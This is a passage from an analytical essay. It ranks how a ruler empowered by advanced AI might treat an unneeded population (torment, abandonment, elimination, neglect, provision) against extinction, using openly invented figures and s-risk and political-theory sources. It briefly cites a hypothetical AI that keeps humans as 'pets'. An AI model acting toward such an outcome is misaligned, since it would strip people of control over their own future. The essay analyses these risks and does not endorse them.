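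Foreign patrons have mattered more. Besides helping to depose Said, the British helped to remove Sheikh Shakhbut of Abu Dhabi in 1966. He had been reluctant to spend his oil money, and his brother Zayed, who replaced him, spent it freely. Patrons don't always make rulers more generous, since a ruler with a strong foreign protector may feel free to ignore his people. But two of the best-known examples of Gulf generosity began when outsiders helped to remove a ruler who was reluctant to spend. A ruler with the strongest AI in the world might be impossible to remove.

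No oil-rich ruler could be sure of avoiding a revolt either. The Shah of Iran lost his throne in 1979, and Libyan rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Fear of a similar fate may have led other rulers to spend more on their people, and to imprison more of them, than they otherwise would have. Judging from the oil states, we could therefore overestimate both how kind and how cruel a completely secure ruler would be.

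Survivorship bias is another problem with generalising from the Gulf. It arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted, and Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the Gulf's small oil monarchies are an example. Their subject is whether oil prevents democracy, but the same bias may affect the evidence on welfare, much of which comes from the same few countries. They also find that oil's political effects differ widely between regions, and that Latin America's oil producers became democratic while those in the Middle East did not.

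Finally, AI might make people's work worthless, which oil did not do. Omani farmers and fishermen could still feed themselves under Said, so he mostly ignored them. A ruler with AI who provided as little as Said did would be abandoning anyone who had lived on wages.

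## Which outcomes would be worse than extinction

A clerk whom the ruler had abandoned would suffer terribly, but abandonment tends to kill its victims, and people with no food at all usually die within two or three months. To torment the same clerk, the ruler would have to keep him alive by feeding him, treating his injuries and preventing his suicide, and the torment could last as long as the ruler held power.

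Torment is the worst of the five treatments, judged by the suffering and the good lives each would contain. Abandonment is next, followed by elimination, which is usually quicker and so involves less suffering, although driving people out can turn into abandonment if nowhere will take them. Abandonment and elimination leave no good lives except those of survivors. People the ruler ignores have harder lives than people with a working state, but they can still enjoy life and raise children. People the ruler provides for have the best lives, at least materially.

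Lasting pain may be worse than a quick death, although many people would consider being killed worse than being abandoned, because killing seems more wicked than neglect. In *Putting Cruelty First*, the political theorist Shklar (1982) recounts that the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne considered any punishment beyond killing cruel, and insisted on this despite the Church's objections.

### A worked example

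The numbers in this table are invented. They rate a year of a person's life on a scale where 0 is no better or worse than dreamless sleep. A world where everyone had died painlessly would also score 0, so any future with a negative total is worse than extinction on this measure.

| Treatment | People at any one time | Quality of life | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torment | 100 million | −100 | 10,000 | −100 trillion |
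| Abandon | 8 billion | −20 | 5 | −800 billion |
| Eliminate | 8 billion | −100 | 0.1 | −80 billion |
| Ignore | 1 billion | +5 | 1,000 | +5 trillion |
| Provide | 8 billion | +20 | 1,000 | +160 trillion |

Five years of abandonment is long enough for people to decline slowly, selling what they own and living on scraps. The longer periods would require either new generations to replace the old or medicine to keep the same people alive.

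A tormented person suffers as much in one year as an abandoned person does in five. Torment has one-eightieth as many victims at a time, but it lasts so much longer that it is 125 times as bad in total. Even a 1 percent chance of torment, with an expected value of −1 trillion, is worse than the certainty that the ruler will abandon everyone alive.

Abandonment and elimination also have totals below zero, but a few survivors could change that. If 1 percent of the eight billion people found somewhere to live, and their descendants lived at +5 for two thousand years, those lives would offset all the suffering in the total.

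### How long it lasts and how likely it is

In the example, torment adds 10 billion to the total suffering each year, so it takes 80 years to match the 800 billion from abandoning everybody. If torment is only a possibility, it is worse on average than certain abandonment when

chance of torment × years it would last > 80

If torment would last ten thousand years, any chance of it above 0.8 percent is worse than abandonment. If it would last a thousand years, the chance has to be above 8 percent. If it would end after twenty years with an elderly ruler's death, it would be less bad than abandonment even if it were certain.

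No government has lasted ten thousand years. If the ruler had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of relenting, dying or losing power, the torment would last a thousand years on average. A 1 percent chance of that torment would then count for −100 billion, an eighth of the figure for abandonment.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a regime could outlast all earlier ones. Althaus and colleagues suggest that life extension, or a working computer copy of the ruler's brain, could let one person rule indefinitely. Strong defences might prevent other countries from intervening, as nuclear weapons protect North Korea today, or those countries might not care enough about distant victims to try. If humanity spread into space, fanatics with only 1 percent of the territory could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

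Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of torment. If the chance of a psychopathic ruler is 4 percent, as in the earlier example, and one psychopath in ten would want to torment people for ten thousand years and could do it, the chance of torment is 0.4 percent, which counts for −400 billion. An even chance that the ruler abandons everybody would also count for −400 billion. Slightly different guesses would make either torment or abandonment count for more, and this estimate leaves out rulers who are not psychopaths but think that people deserve to suffer, a belief that surveys suggest is fairly common.

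If the torment lasts long enough, almost any probability of it is enough. For a million years of torment, the probability would only need to be one in 12,500. Anyone could win an argument of this kind by imagining a longer torment, which is a good reason to distrust the most extreme versions. But 0.4 percent is not an absurdly small chance. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any one year.

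### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

Even the torment in the example is probably too small to be an s-risk. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes even present-day factory farming, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. A ruler could hardly cause that much suffering with the people already alive. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) therefore treats the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor. Without that ability, a ruler could make lives horrible and very long, but the number of victims would be limited.

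Baumann divides s-risks into agential (deliberate), incidental (a by-product of something else) and natural ones. People who would prefer to avoid the suffering can still cause an incidental s-risk if they are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Wild animals suffering on a great many planets would be a natural s-risk.

Torment by a ruler would be agential if it happened on a large enough scale, and suffering from neglect would be incidental. The agential type also includes threats. A ruler with nothing to gain from hurting his own subjects might still threaten to torment them if a rival ruler who cared about them would make concessions to save them. If the rival refused, the first ruler might carry out the threat so that others would believe the next one.

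Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a huge new source of natural suffering. If people took wild animals to other planets, any resulting suffering would count as incidental rather than natural. He also warns that scenarios nobody has thought of might account for most of the risk, and that vivid examples can seem more likely than they are. The warning about vivid examples applies especially to torture chambers, which are much easier to picture than a badly designed economy.

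### Whether deliberate harm will come to matter most

Disease, accidents and hunger now kill far more people than cruelty does, but Althaus and colleagues think this will plausibly reverse. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because people have learned how to prevent them. As technology improves, people can prevent more of the harms that nobody wants. A civilisation at "technological maturity", with tremendous control over the world, would suffer mainly from what its most powerful members chose to do. Althaus and colleagues therefore left accidental famines out of their list of atrocities, because they think deliberate killing is a better guide to the harm people will do once they have the means.

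The argument is convincing for harms like plague, which almost everybody would rather avoid, but weaker for suffering that comes with something people want. Factory farming expanded as technology improved, because crowding animals together made meat cheaper. Althaus and colleagues themselves call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

A more advanced society might grow meat without animals, and animal farms would lose customers once that meat was cheaper or tasted better. So incidental suffering should last only where causing it remains the most efficient way to get something. Nobody knows how often that would be the case. Baumann points out that animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that something like pain might also be an efficient way to train artificial minds.

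Incidental suffering would at least be easier to stop than deliberate cruelty. If painless machines cost about the same as machines that suffered, a ruler with a slight dislike of suffering would choose the painless ones, but a sadist would not.

### How neglect could be worse than extinction

The ignored people in the example live at +5, which assumes they have enough land and freedom. If they had slightly too little land and lived at −1 instead, a billion of them over a thousand years would bring the total to −1 trillion, which is worse than abandoning all eight billion. People who can barely feed themselves still have children, so their hardship can continue for generations.

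It is hard to know whether such lives would be worth living. Most very poor people want to go on living, and they have friends and families as well as hunger. That is some evidence that their lives are worth living, although people also hold on to life because they fear death or have children to look after. Althaus and colleagues describe the lives of most of North Korea's 26 million people as filled with misery. Nearly half are malnourished, and the state keeps people from leaving. But much of this misery arises because North Korea's rulers need their people's labour and fear their disloyalty. People whose ruler ignored them could move, try other crops or have fewer children.

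If animals count, a ruler could provide generously for people and still create a future worse than extinction. Suppose eight billion people at +20 ate meat from farms that held 100 billion animals at −2. Each year the people would add 160 billion to the total and the animals would subtract 200 billion. If the ruler abandoned everyone instead, those farms would close. Wild animals would outlive humanity, though. They make up the vast majority of beings that can feel, and many of them starve or get eaten, so anyone who counts animals cannot score human extinction as zero.

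The largest numbers involve digital minds. A ruler who no longer needed people's work would need the work of AI systems instead. If those systems could suffer, they would be in much the same position as Leopold's villagers, needed but easy to replace. Baumann suggests several ways in which such minds might suffer without anybody intending it:

- Their owners might use painful training because it produced better workers.
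- An AI system might run many simulations of people to study human psychology or predict what a rival would do.
- People might enjoy violent games in which the characters could really feel.

Baumann (2017) mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for harm to minds inside a simulation, "mindcrime".

If the ruler ran 10 trillion digital workers who were only slightly unhappy, at −0.1, their suffering over a thousand years would total −1,000 trillion, ten times the total for torment. Even with only a one in ten chance that they felt anything, the expected total would be −100 trillion. But if they slightly enjoyed their work, at +0.1, this would be by far the best future in the example. The calculation also assumes that enough mild discomfort can add up to something worse than torture, which many people deny.

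Martin lists continued animal suffering and suffering AI among futures that could be much worse than necessary without looking like a catastrophe. Most of the other dangers in Martin's report have ratings for severity and plausibility, but these have only question marks. Martin explains that their severity depends partly on philosophical assumptions, such as whether preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

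### How the ranking depends on what one counts

The totals so far count every good or bad year equally, whoever lives it. Other moral views lead to different rankings. To compare them, suppose an ignored person's +5 is +10 of happiness and −5 of suffering, and the +20 of a person the ruler provides for is +21 of happiness and −1 of suffering. Suppose also that people alive today would live another 40 years if nobody killed or abandoned them.

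| Treatment | Everyone's happiness and suffering | Suffering only | Only people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torment | −100 trillion | −100 trillion | −400 billion |
| Abandon | −800 billion | −800 billion | −800 billion |
| Eliminate | −80 billion | −80 billion | −80 billion |
| Ignore | +5 trillion | −5 trillion | +200 billion |
| Provide | +160 trillion | −8 trillion | +6.4 trillion |

If future lives count as much as present ones, extinction is a disaster mainly because it stops those lives from happening. A painless extinction scores 160 trillion less than a future in which the ruler provides for everyone, and by comparison, whether people die quickly or slowly hardly matters. A ruler who merely ignores people also wastes most of what the future could have held. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* gives a similar example, in which an AI system keeps humans as "pets", which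 limits their growth but doesn't make them suffer immensely.

People who take this view might accept some risk of torment. Suppose a policy made extinction two percentage points less likely, but made torment and a generous ruler each one point more likely. On average, the policy would lose 1 trillion through torment and gain 1.6 trillion through generosity, so it would be worth adopting.

If only suffering counts, ignoring people and providing for them both look terrible. Eight billion comfortable people would suffer more in total over a thousand years, from troubles like headaches and broken hearts, than eight billion starving people would in five years. Few people accept this conclusion. A milder view gives suffering extra weight. If suffering counts double, the lives of ignored people have a net value of exactly zero, while the lives of people the ruler provides for are still very good.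 Another view counts only extreme suffering, so ordinary troubles don't count and neither ignoring people nor providing for them is worse than extinction.

Knutsson, who doubts that anything has positive value for its own sake, gives an argument that doesn't rely on adding up benefits and harms. If somebody needs urgent treatment to avoid a lifetime of pain, it seems right to drive them to hospital a little faster than usual, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be wrong to endanger pedestrians just to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson argues that exposing people to extreme suffering without their consent is especially hard to justify when it is done to give others a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. A happy life for somebody who would otherwise never exist may be such a benefit. He concludes that we should generally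 try to prevent extinction only in ways that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

This is a strong objection to risking torment for the sake of people who do not exist yet. It is weaker when people alive now are in danger, because saving them from a frightening early death is more than a pure benefit. It also does not justify causing an extinction, because killing people without their consent would wrong them, even if one thought an empty world was better than the future they faced.

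If only people alive now count, abandonment becomes worse than torment. The tormented people would die within a few decades, and the suffering of later generations would not count. If medicine kept the original victims alive for ten thousand years, the total would return to −100 trillion. An obvious flaw in this view is that a ruler could breed a new population to torture without doing anything that counted as bad. Many of its supporters therefore add that it is wrong to create people who will suffer, even though there is no duty to create happy ones. With that addition, torment is again the worst of the five treatments.

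### Taking people's land and letting them starve

These totals don't measure how much a ruler is to blame. Shklar describes cruelty as "the wilful inflicting of physical pain on a weaker being" to cause anguish and fear. Putting cruelty first, in her sense, means treating it as the worst of all evils and accepting no higher purpose as an excuse for it. She is ranking vices, so her view doesn't imply that torturing one person is worse than letting a million starve.

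A ruler who let people starve without wanting to hurt them would not be cruel by this definition. Shklar calls such failures passive injustice in *Giving Injustice Its Due*. She takes the idea from Cicero, who wrote that anyone who could prevent a wrong and did not was as guilty as if he had deserted his country. Most of her examples are citizens who ignore fraud or violence, but she also includes the indifferent ruler who does nothing about social and natural disasters. She considers passive injustice very grave in a public official.

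Invernizzi notes in *Putting Public Cruelty First* (2026) that Shklar applied the idea only to citizens of constitutional democracies, because nobody can reasonably expect people living under terror to behave like free citizens. Her reason for excusing frightened subjects hardly applies to the ruler who frightens them.

In *Injustice and the Victim's Voice*, a review of Shklar's later book, Yack (1991) explains that more power brings more responsibility for what one fails to prevent. An earthquake is a misfortune, but its victims also suffer an injustice if officials could have prevented much of the harm. What counts as unavoidable therefore depends partly on technology. A ruler who could support everyone on about 1 percent of the world's output could not blame a famine on the weather the way a medieval king could.

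A ruler is even more responsible for his subjects' hunger if he first took what they lived on. If drought ruins a herder's pasture, a ruler who sends no grain has failed to help, but if the ruler fences off the pasture and sends no grain, he has caused the hunger himself. It would be wrong to call that an omission.

The clerk's case is less clear, because nobody took anything from him. Machines did his job for less, and his wages stopped. But if he planted potatoes on the ruler's land or took food from the ruler's warehouse, guards or machines would stop him, and using force against a hungry man is an act. Property owners do the same today, and we don't usually accuse them of killing anybody, but most hungry people today can look for work or ask for relief somewhere else. The philosopher John Locke defended people's right to take unowned land, at least where they left "enough, and as good"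 for others. A ruler who held nearly all the land and energy, and left people no way to earn a living, would clearly fail that test.

A ruler who knows that people will starve but does not want them to suffer is neglectful rather than cruel. One way to tell is that a neglectful ruler would let people eat food they found elsewhere. The Sudanese government, by contrast, seems to have used hunger in the oil region to move people into towns that its army held, which is cruelty as a means to an end.

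Treating neglect as the greater evil is also risky. Douglass (2023) argues in *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear* that people who focus too much on the duties of democratic citizenship may come to think injustice is worse than cruelty, and that this could make cruelty easier. For example, a government might torture suspected hoarders to feed the hungry.

Cruelty is also harder to escape than neglect, because a ruler who wants people to suffer has a reason to bring them back if they leave, while one who doesn't care whether they live has no reason to stop them from leaving.
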